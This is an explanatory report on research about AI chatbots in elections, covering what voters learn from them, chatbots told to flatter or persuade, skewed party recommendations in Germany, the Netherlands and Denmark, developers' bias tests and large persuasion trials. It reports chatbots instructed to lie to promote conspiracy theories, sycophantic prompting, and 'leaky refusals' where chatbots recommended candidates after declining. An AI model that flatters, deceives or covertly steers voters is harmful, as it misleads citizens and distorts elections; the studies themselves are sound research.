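The participants also rated how much they agreed with progressive and conservative opinions on the four topics. After researching a topic, they agreed more with the progressive opinions and less with the conservative ones. The shift was 0.23 on the model's scale, nearly as large as the gain in knowledge. It was almost identical for chatbot users and searchers. Research with either tool had no clear effect on trust in institutions, experts or the media.

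Several things could explain the progressive shift. The facts on these topics may have favoured progressive positions, or at least the opinions that the researchers chose. Alternatively, the pages that search engines rank highly may lean progressive, and so may chatbots, which learn from much the same pages. In that case both groups would have shifted together, and comparing chatbots with search could not have revealed the slant they shared.

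### Chatbots told to persuade or flatter

Luettgau and colleagues recruited another 1,711 people to test whether a system prompt could make a chatbot worse for users' knowledge. Everyone in this part used GPT-4o, so there was no search group. Some people got the default version. Others got a sycophantic version, instructed to support whatever the user already believed, or a persuasive version, instructed to support a randomly chosen viewpoint, which matched the user's own about half the time.

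The researchers again found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.03, with plausible values from −0.06 to 0.12. They concluded that the instructions did not change people's views any more than the default chatbot did.

However, the trial was not well suited to detecting such a change. Suppose two people rate the same false statement at 4. The chatbot argues for it with one of them, who moves to 5, and against it with the other, who moves to 3. Both have changed their minds, but the average is still 4. The effects of flattery can also cancel out in the average if people who were right and people who were wrong both become surer of themselves. The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe includes a term for the type of instruction but not for the direction in which the chatbot argued.

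The result therefore shows that these instructions did not make people noticeably less accurate on average, but some people may still have changed their minds. A developer who wanted to steer voters would choose one direction and keep to it. Velez and colleagues instructed a chatbot to present a more positive view of social media and paid people to discuss the subject with it. The participants' attitudes toward social media became more positive.

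### A chatbot built on the official voter guide

California sends voters an official guide to ballot measures, with impartial analysis and arguments from both sides. The November 2024 edition was 144 pages long. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested whether a chatbot could make the guide easier to use. Their chatbot, built on GPT-4o mini, drew its answers only from the guide.

In October 2024 the researchers recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each to one of three ballot propositions. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let local governments expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half the participants got BallotBot and half got the relevant part of the guide as a web page. Participants then took a five-question quiz with the chatbot or guide open beside it, and earned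 20 cents per correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the guide's opening pages, and three were in-depth, with answers further in.

The table gives the main results, with approximate intervals.

| Outcome | Guide group | Difference with BallotBot, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct | 82% | −0.9 | −4 to 2 |
| In-depth questions correct | 76% | +13.7 | 11 to 16 |
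| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 25% | −13.6 | −17 to −10 |
| Quiz a week later, without the chatbot or guide | 66% | −0.3 | −4 to 3 |
| Voted on the assigned proposition | 85% | −0.7 | −5 to 4 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 32 | 66% | +1.0 | −10 to 12 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 33 | 53% | +8.6 | −5 to 22 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 36 | 53% | +9.0 | −3 to 21 |

BallotBot cut the share of wrong answers to in-depth questions from about 24% to 11%, a much larger advantage than any chatbot showed over search in the UK trial. Part of the reason is that the guide is hard to search. The researchers worded the quiz so that people could not find the answers by searching the guide for matching text. BallotBot's users could paste in the question, and about 35% of their messages were copied quiz questions.

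The score therefore measures how well people can find a fact rather than what they know. Finding facts is still useful to a voter who fills in a mail ballot at home with a phone nearby. A week later, participants answered three more questions without the chatbot or the guide, and the two groups did equally well. The trial had no group without a source of information, so it can't show whether both groups remembered something from the first session or neither did.

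Only about 13% of the guide group reopened the guide during that week, and the BallotBot group was no more likely to return to BallotBot. BallotBot users who did return scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than those who did not. People who returned to the guide did no better on the quiz but wrote better reasons for their voting intentions. People who choose to return are probably more interested in politics to begin with, so neither pattern is good evidence of the tools' effects.

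Ash and colleagues counted people as overconfident when they were highly certain of a wrong answer. BallotBot halved overconfidence on the in-depth questions because people gave fewer wrong answers, while their average confidence barely changed. This benefit depends on the chatbot being reliable. If BallotBot had been wrong as often as the weaker chatbots in the audits, people might have been just as confident and much less accurate.

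BallotBot also seemed to make it easier to take an interest. At the end of the first session, about 12% of its users clicked through to information on another proposition, compared with 7% of the guide group. BallotBot users also spent 80% longer looking for answers to questions they had written themselves, though they were no more likely to report finding one. They may have spent some of that extra time typing and waiting for replies.

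The results on voting are the least certain. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or vote choice, but only 218 to 262 people reported how they had voted on each proposition, so the trial could have missed a large effect. For Proposition 33, the results are compatible with anything from a 5-point shift towards "no" to a 22-point shift towards "yes". Proposition 32 failed by 51% to 49%, so even a 2-point shift across the electorate would have changed the outcome.

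### Two other comparisons with search

Neither of these trials included people who had no help at all, but Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* did. In two nationally representative US experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google Search or nothing. ChatGPT users learned more than people without internet help and were confident in what they had learned. On most measures they did about as well as Google users, which agrees with the UK result. However, people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material they had researched better than Google users did.

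In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared the news articles that GPT-4o and Google News retrieved for 80,640 political queries in 11 countries, and found that GPT-4o's were less relevant and more controversial. They then ran an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Participants who got their news through GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when the news came through a chatbot conversation.

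Women and non-binary participants gained more knowledge than men, but their accuracy also fell further. If that pattern held among voters generally, chatbots could narrow the gender gap in political knowledge while widening the gap in accuracy, and the people affected might not notice because they would feel better informed.

But the experiment is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. Participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that worked from a set of news articles and had instructions to act as a tutor rather than answer questions directly. Some of the quiz questions also had debatable answers. One asked which topic commentators expected to be a significant factor for voters in 2024, and the researchers accepted climate change but not health care or tax, presumably because of what the articles said. The finding on gender is based on about 320 women and non-binary people spread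 across four versions of the task. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate.

### When people follow a chatbot into error

A chatbot that has the facts right can make people's beliefs somewhat more accurate. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 US election. Participants rated a true or false statement about a topic such as immigration or inflation, read three replies to it, and could then change their rating. Other participants wrote all three replies for the control group, while an AI model wrote one of the three for the treatment group, using news articles and tailoring its style to the reader.

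People in the treatment group moved 0.35 points towards the truth on a five-point scale, compared with 0.10 in the control group. They could also choose whose replies to see in later rounds, and 70% chose the AI at least once. Only 51% thought they had interacted with a bot. But Proma and colleagues had told the model which statements were true, so their experiment shows what an AI with perfect information can do. They warn that a malicious version could spread falsehoods in the same way.

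Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs that people already hold. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI that checked each person's own claim against the evidence reduced their confidence in it more than simply being told the claim was wrong. The strongest believers changed most. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A voter should expect to learn much less from asking an ordinary question, because the chatbots in such trials are designed to correct one particular belief.

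The same willingness to follow a chatbot does harm when the chatbot is wrong. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues studied how people respond to an AI's verdict on the news. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group judged whether each headline was accurate, and another said whether they would share it.

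DeVerna and colleagues found that an AI was good at identifying false headlines, but this did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. When the AI labelled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less. Its verdicts could also make people believe some dubious headlines more.

An accurate fact-checker can leave people worse at judging the news. Suppose that people believe 60% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, a gap of 40 points. An AI flags nearly all the false headlines, but people already doubted most of those, so belief in false headlines falls only to 15%. It also calls some true headlines false, which lowers belief in true headlines overall to 50%. The gap shrinks to 35 points, even though the AI was right about most headlines and would have done well in an audit that scored only its answers.

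*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a chatbot misleads people on purpose. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

The chatbots substantially raised belief in conspiracy theories when they argued for them and lowered it by similarly substantial amounts when they argued against them. The researchers found that the truth had no consistent advantage, although arguing against a theory produced more of the very large changes in belief. Participants rated a chatbot that promoted a conspiracy theory as more informative than one that debunked it, and trusted AI more afterward. This is a good reason not to rely on surveys in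 which most users call chatbots accurate.

The UK trial found no such effect from a persuasive chatbot, probably because the chatbot argued for randomly chosen viewpoints, whose effects could cancel out. Costello and colleagues had their chatbot argue in one direction about a single claim, and measured how far people's views moved in that direction.

They also found that a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments, and that GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Adding an instruction to give only accurate information made the chatbots much less effective at promoting the theories. The developer, or whoever else writes the system prompt, decides whether to include that instruction.

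### What the comparison with search leaves out

In 2024 chatbots and search engines were still fairly easy to separate. Luettgau and colleagues describe their search group as searching without AI, but acknowledge that most search engines now place AI summaries among their results. A voter who searches today may read an AI's answer before seeing any web page, so a new trial of chatbots against search would partly compare one AI answer with another. The comparison would also depend on the date and the subject, since in February 2026 Google replaced its written answers to many election questions with lists of links.

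The chatbots have also changed since the UK and California trials, which used models from 2024. Luettgau and colleagues note that they did not test newer chatbots that can search the web. Newer models make fewer errors on basic facts, which should help people learn, but those that search can pick up fabrications such as the fake midterm polls. The UK trial is a poor guide to the combined effect of these two changes.

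The participants were also completing a task set by researchers. People in the UK trial spent about nine minutes on each topic, far longer than most voters would spend on a passing question about immigration. In ordinary use, people who care little about politics may never ask a chatbot about it, and those who do ask may stop at the first answer. A trial that gives everyone the same task can show what people are able to learn from a chatbot, but it probably overstates how much they learn in ordinary use.

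People also choose how to phrase their questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025) found in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people's search habits can reinforce what they already believe when search tools are designed to return the most relevant results. A supporter of rent caps might ask how they help tenants, while an opponent might ask how they discourage building. Each gets a relevant and possibly accurate answer that covers only one side of the issue.

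Google, ChatGPT and Microsoft's AI-powered Bing all tended to confirm people's existing views. A trial could therefore find a chatbot and a search engine equally good even though both have this flaw. Leung and Urminsky found that changing the tool's algorithm worked better than changing how users search, so developers may be better placed than voters to fix the problem.

The trials provide the least evidence on what voters still know when they vote. Luettgau and colleagues questioned participants right after the research session. Only Ash and colleagues gave a second political quiz after a delay, and a fifth of their participants did not return for it. To settle the matter, a trial would need to include people with no source of information, use current chatbots and search pages, and test everyone again, without help, on the day they vote.

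## What chatbots do when asked whom to vote for

In several European countries, many voters choose a party with help from voting advice applications, questionnaires such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer that match voters with parties. Others now ask a chatbot, which can do much the same matching, but nobody can inspect how it does so. In tests, chatbots recommended some parties far too often and others almost never.

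### How a voting advice application makes a match

The Wahl-O-Mat, run by the civic education agency Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, shows the user 38 policy statements. The user can agree, disagree, take a neutral position or skip each one, and the tool compares these answers with the parties' own. Under the agency's scoring sheet, *Rechenmodell* (2022), a party earns 2 points if its answer matches the user's, 1 point if only one of them is neutral, and 0 if they take opposite sides. Statements the user marks as most important count double. A party's final score is the share of possible points it earned.

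Suppose a voter supports a rent cap and counts it double, opposes a motorway speed limit and is neutral on nuclear power.

| Statement | Voter | Party A | Party B | Points for A | Points for B | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap rents (counts double) | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Limit motorway speeds | Disagree | Agree | Disagree | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Build nuclear plants | Neutral | Disagree | Neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 |
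| Total | | | | 5 (62.5%) | 4 (50%) | 8 |

Party A comes first only because of the double weight. If every statement counted once, A would have 3 points out of 6 and B would have 4. The voter chose the double weight and can change it to see how the scores change.

The tool's makers also influence the result, because they choose the statements and the scoring rule. But both are public, so a party that feels unfairly treated can recalculate the results. The rule is also stable, since the agency's *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014) awards the same points. The agency says the tool provides information and does not advise people how to vote.

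### What changes when a chatbot does the matching

Users tell a chatbot in their own words what they care about instead of filling in a fixed questionnaire, so they can skip topics that don't interest them. But two people with the same views may describe them differently and get different advice.

There are also no published weights for each issue, so if a voter mentions rents, schools and immigration, nobody can look up how much each counted towards the recommendation. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, point out that a language model's answers are partly random, so no one can explain with certainty why it recommended a particular party to a particular voter. They add that the values a developer instils in training may affect the choice in ways that are almost impossible to trace.

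The Wahl-O-Mat takes each party's positions from the party itself, while a chatbot relies on its training or on web pages. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that in the company's search test for the US midterms, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. For the rest, they relied on their training, which may be out of date.

### Gemini's advice to 6,022 German voters

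Atkinson and Saproza ran the most detailed test of a chatbot as a voting advice application. They used the answers of 6,022 people who had told a major academic survey how they voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given a position from 1 to 11 on three issues: taxes versus social services, immigration, and climate protection versus economic growth. They had also rated each issue's importance to them from 1 to 5.

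The researchers gave these answers to Google's Gemini 3 Flash in batches of 20 voters, leaving out age, education and other personal details. They told it to name one party each person should vote for and give no explanation.

They compared its choices with those of a simple matching model rather than with the Wahl-O-Mat. The model used the positions of seven parties from a 2024 survey of experts. For each of three issues, it multiplied the distance between voter and party by the importance the voter gave the issue. For example, if the voter was at 9 on immigration, the party was at 7, and the voter rated the issue 5 for importance, the weighted distance was 2 × 5 = 10. The model added up the three weighted distances and chose the party with the smallest total.

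Gemini chose the same party as the model for 68% of voters. It chose the party the person had actually voted for in just over a third of cases. If everyone had followed Gemini's advice, just over half would have ended up with a party closer to their views on the three issues, and just over 12% with one further away. The average gain was equivalent to moving about 1.5 points closer on the 11-point scale for an issue of the highest importance.

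That gain is less impressive than it sounds, because people also vote on pensions, foreign policy, the candidates and which coalition they want. Almost any method that considers only three issues will do better on those three than their real votes. Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge this and treat the matching model as the harder test, which Gemini failed for nearly a third of voters.

The errors also favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD to 29% of voters, while the matching model recommended it to 19%, a difference of about 600 people. Just under 15% of the sample had voted for the AfD. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2% of voters, compared with the model's 5%, and hardly ever chose the BSW, a small party that doesn't fit neatly on the left or right.

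Most of these errors kept the voter on the same side of politics. The additional AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the model had matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and most of Die Linke's missing voters went to the centre-left SPD. However, Gemini recommended the AfD to a sizeable share of the BSW's matches, and the CDU/CSU to a significant number of the SPD's.

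When the researchers repeated the test, Gemini recommended the same party as before to 85% of voters. The rest got different advice for identical answers, which can't happen with a fixed scoring rule. But each party's share of the recommendations was almost the same in both runs, so chance does not explain the lean towards the AfD.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest three possible causes. The AfD attracts a lot of media and academic attention, so it may appear more often in Gemini's training data than smaller parties do. Gemini may also rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want strict limits towards the AfD. Or it may weight the issues in its own way. The data can't show which explanation is right.

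The study's best argument for chatbot advice is that people with less interest in politics and less education were predicted to gain more from it. The predicted gain was 43% larger for the least interested than for the most interested, and 32% larger for the least educated than for the most educated. People who follow politics closely have usually found a party that suits them, so advice can improve their choice less.

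### Favoured parties in the Netherlands and Denmark

Tests in other countries also found that chatbots concentrated their recommendations on a few parties. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the national data protection authority compared four chatbots with two voting advice applications, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. According to Euronews (2025), the authority gave 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat. Because each party had the same number of profiles, a good matching tool should have recommended the parties about equally often.

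Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reported that chatbots put the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl (2025) named four parties, including the Christian democratic CDA, that the chatbots hardly ever suggested. The authority told voters not to use chatbots for voting advice. It stressed that the bias was not deliberate, according to The Jakarta Post (2025).

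In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested chatbots with fictitious voters built from real candidates' answers to a voting questionnaire. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often, and some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). The researchers gave the models no background information, so a chatbot that searches the web might do better.

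Brandl and colleagues also had the models answer the policy questions themselves, and all of their answers were at the centre or left of centre. But the models' recommendations didn't lean the same way. Liberal Alliance is a right-wing party, and the main beneficiary in Germany was the AfD. A model's stated opinions are therefore a poor guide to which parties it will favour when advising voters. Fame doesn't fully explain the recommendations either, because Venstre has led many Danish governments.

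### What developers promise

Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates, even when a user explicitly asked. *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI's statement for the midterms, contains no such explicit rule. It says that ChatGPT is objective by default "with the user in control" and is designed not to nudge people by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. OpenAI also bans political advertising on ChatGPT and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

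Anthropic trains Claude to give opposing views equal depth and rigour, and tells it to do so in the system prompt of its own app. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the traits Anthropic rewards in training, such as discussing different perspectives on political parties without taking sides. Businesses that build their own products on Claude do not have to follow these standards, so the same model may behave differently in those products.

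Other developers have promised less. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) promised that Google's AI products would show official voting information, but did not mention endorsements or political bias. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found no information about election safeguards for Meta's chatbot and no clear election policy at xAI. It also cited a San Francisco Standard report that Grok would readily endorse candidates.

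### How developers measure even-handedness

Anthropic tests for bias with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. It might ask a model for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. A second AI model checks whether both responses are equally thorough and helpful. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

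In November 2025 Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 such pairs covering 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. In April 2026 it reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The judge in the 2025 test was itself a Claude model, but GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched the Claude judge's 92% of the time. A bigger problem is that Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none, and Anthropic found that a system prompt can noticeably change a model's score. The test also covered mainly US politics and assessed only one reply at a time.

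OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, each in five versions ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults that an AI judge looks for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
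- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models, the worst of which scored 0.138. All the models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, and strongly worded liberal questions biased their answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did.

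OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out web search, which chatbots often use for questions about current candidates.

Neither method tests which party a chatbot recommends to a voter. A model could write equally good essays for the AfD and the CDU/CSU and still recommend the AfD to too many conservative voters. Gemini scored highest in Anthropic's test, and a later Gemini model showed this lean in Germany. The versions and countries differ, but the comparison shows why a high even-handedness score gives voters little assurance that a chatbot's recommendation will be fair.

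Both companies also count unjustified refusals to discuss politics as a fault. They therefore want a chatbot to discuss abortion, gun laws and the candidates' records with a voter without recommending a candidate. Once the voter has said what matters to them and the chatbot has described where each candidate stands, little more is needed to make a recommendation.

### Refusals that did not last

The US public broadcaster NPR tested how well chatbots kept to that limit. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about New York races from governor down to the state assembly. NPR used three invented voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn worried about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations.

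All five chatbots declined at first to recommend candidates, and Gemini kept declining for all three voters. The other four never gave the independent a list, but they later gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who fitted their stated views. Tim Chambers, who reviewed the transcripts and works for the consultancy behind the largest midterm audit, said the audit's researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, said a rule against recommending candidates "has to work every time".

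OpenAI replied that the test deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said Claude had presented its two lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts. The company also said that people rarely ask for voting advice, and that it had recently updated the default instructions in its app to improve how Claude handles such requests. Meta pointed to its spending on safety and security. SpaceX, which now makes Grok, did not respond to NPR.

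OpenAI is right that a handful of conversations can't show how often voters get such lists, but they do show that a chatbot may answer after first refusing. This also happened to Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter who got a recommendation from Claude after it had declined. Atkinson and Saproza likewise found that the models they tried would usually recommend a party if pressed.

Anthropic's defence also has some merit. A list of candidates who support abortion rights is closer to a search result than to an endorsement, as long as it is complete and correct. The answers to NPR's three voters suggest that the chatbots may simply have matched an issue to a party and listed its candidates. Abortion and guns clearly divide the two parties, whereas candidates of both promise to lower the cost of living. If the chatbots did work this way, the two voters they helped were probably the ones who needed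 help least.

### Whether chatbots should give such advice

The case for chatbot advice is that voters would otherwise rely on a quick search, a party label or a guess, any of which may serve them worse than a chatbot's imperfect match. Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that most people are unlikely to spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search instead, but thinks AI tools are becoming more accurate.

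Voting advice applications do little for the people who most need them. According to Atkinson and Saproza, their heaviest users are young, highly educated and very interested in politics. A chatbot is on many people's phones and answers questions in everyday language, so it might reach other voters. The benefit could be large, since the least interested voters gained most in the German study. But that study gave advice to everyone in the sample, including people who would never ask a chatbot for it.

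The strongest argument against chatbots' voting advice is that voters can't see its errors. When Gemini recommends the AfD instead of the CDU/CSU to a German conservative, the advice looks reasonable because the AfD shares many of that voter's views. Researchers found the lean only by comparing thousands of recommendations with a published rule. Even then, they couldn't tell whether it came from the training data, the way Gemini represents the parties or a choice by the developer. A company that wanted to help one party could shift close decisions in the same way, and outsiders would find it very hard to prove intent.

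Uneven errors are also worse for an election than random ones. If a chatbot recommends the wrong party to a tenth of its users but spreads the mistakes evenly, the parties' gains and losses largely cancel out. If it sends most of those users to the same party, that party takes votes from the others. Small parties are especially vulnerable because they can lose much of their support when a chatbot almost never names them.

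A total refusal would avoid this, but it would also withhold help from people with no better source, and NPR's test suggests it would be hard to enforce. Velez would prefer AI tools that draw on a curated, verified database of candidates and policies. That would improve the facts behind a recommendation but leave the weights hidden. Researchers have also tried adding chatbots to voting advice applications. The chatbots rephrase confusing statements and explain the background while the user fills in the questionnaire. A public scoring rule can still produce the match, but only voters who open the application will benefit.

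## How a persuasive conversation changes political attitudes

When a chatbot's voting advice leans towards one party, outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone intended it. Persuasion researchers avoid this problem by telling the chatbot which side to take and measuring how far people's attitudes move. In the largest trials, a conversation of about ten minutes moved support for a policy by roughly 9 to 13 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Much of that shift had faded after a month, and nearly all within a year.

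### One trial, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 AI models and 707 positions on political issues. A position might be, for example, that councils should be able to cap rents.

1. The participant rates three statements about rent caps from 0 to 100 and explains their view in a text box. The average of the three ratings is their starting attitude.
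2. Software randomly assigns them to a persuasive chatbot or to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation.
3. The researchers' instructions tell the chatbot to argue for the cap and give it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or citing evidence.
4. The participant and the chatbot exchange between two and ten rounds of messages. The average conversation lasted seven rounds and nine minutes, although people could stop after two rounds and still get their fee.
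5. The participant rates the same three statements again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final attitudes, adjusted for where each person began.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Conversations persuaded people more than a written message did. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. With GPT-4.5, the message moved them 6.9 points and the conversation another 3.6. An earlier study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The later experiments were much larger, so they could detect a smaller advantage. But they don't show that the back-and-forth itself made the conversations more persuasive, because a nine-minute conversation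 probably contains far more than 200 words of argument.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used for their initial training. Developers' later changes to a model could matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, and the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, so an ordinary update can make a chatbot more persuasive without anyone outside the company knowing why.

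The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicts how much a reply will persuade the user. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the user saw only the one the second model scored highest. This increased the persuasive effect by 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify, but by only 0.6 points for the developers' own models. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of that size can run on a laptop, so a campaign could build a persuasive chatbot without any developer's permission. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added almost nothing.

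Tailoring the argument to the individual also added little, despite public concern about it since the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Some chatbots received the participant's starting attitude and reasons, and some of these also received details such as age, ideology and party. Tailoring added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

The choice of strategy made more difference. Chatbots told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Two well-known techniques, appealing to the person's moral values and drawing out their views at length before making an argument, did worse than having no strategy.

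The researchers estimated that combining the best model, training and instructions could shift attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Persuasion about candidates

Many people have thought little about a given policy, but most voters already have a view of the main candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change those views before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The study also included an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

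For the US election, researchers recruited 2,306 citizens and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, says that the researchers told the chatbots to be positive, respectful and fact-based. Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so this was open persuasion rather than manipulation.

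*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes of conversation. Lin and colleagues say the effects they found on candidate preference were larger than those usually found for video adverts.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people whose chatbot supported a candidate with people whose chatbot supported the main rival. For Canada and Poland, it covers the chatbots that were free to use facts.

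| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Extra support, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

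Each figure combines the effects of two chatbots that argued for opposing candidates, so the effect of either one alone is smaller. Among Americans who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot, for example, the share who intended to vote for Harris rose by 2.1 points. The effects may have been larger in Canada and Poland because voters there knew less about the candidates. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about less familiar candidates.

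The US conversations also made people more likely to say they would vote. After talking to a chatbot on their own side, Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher and Trump supporters 2.6 points higher. The gains were largest among people who had not already said they were certain to vote. All of these results are intentions people reported minutes after a conversation, and the researchers did not check how anyone voted.

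Lisa Argyle calls AI "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive" in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary on these experiments and the larger UK ones. Her description fits the US results. A shift of 2 or 3 points could decide a close election, but only if a large share of voters had such a conversation shortly before the vote.

### Chatbots against adverts and expert persuaders

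Campaigns already use adverts to try to persuade voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign adverts as part of two experiments with 19,145 people. The experiments covered a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status.

Chatbots that argued for in-state tuition raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advert of 30 to 60 seconds. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so the researchers used an earlier study's estimate of its effect, which was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. These figures count people who took the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The chatbots also had more time than the adverts, and typically wrote more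 than 600 words in a conversation.

Some models were more persuasive than others. In the second experiment, in November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 18.7% of people to its side after subtracting the control group's figure, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5, 14.7% for Gemini 3 and 11.8% for Grok 4. Developers have since replaced these models, so the order may have changed. Safety training hardly ever stopped a chatbot from arguing its side, and the researchers recorded a refusal in only one conversation across both experiments.

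*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well chatbots and skilled people persuade. Participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The table shows how much each group of humans changed participants' attitudes, compared with a control group that chatted about a neutral topic, and how much more the AI changed them.

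| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
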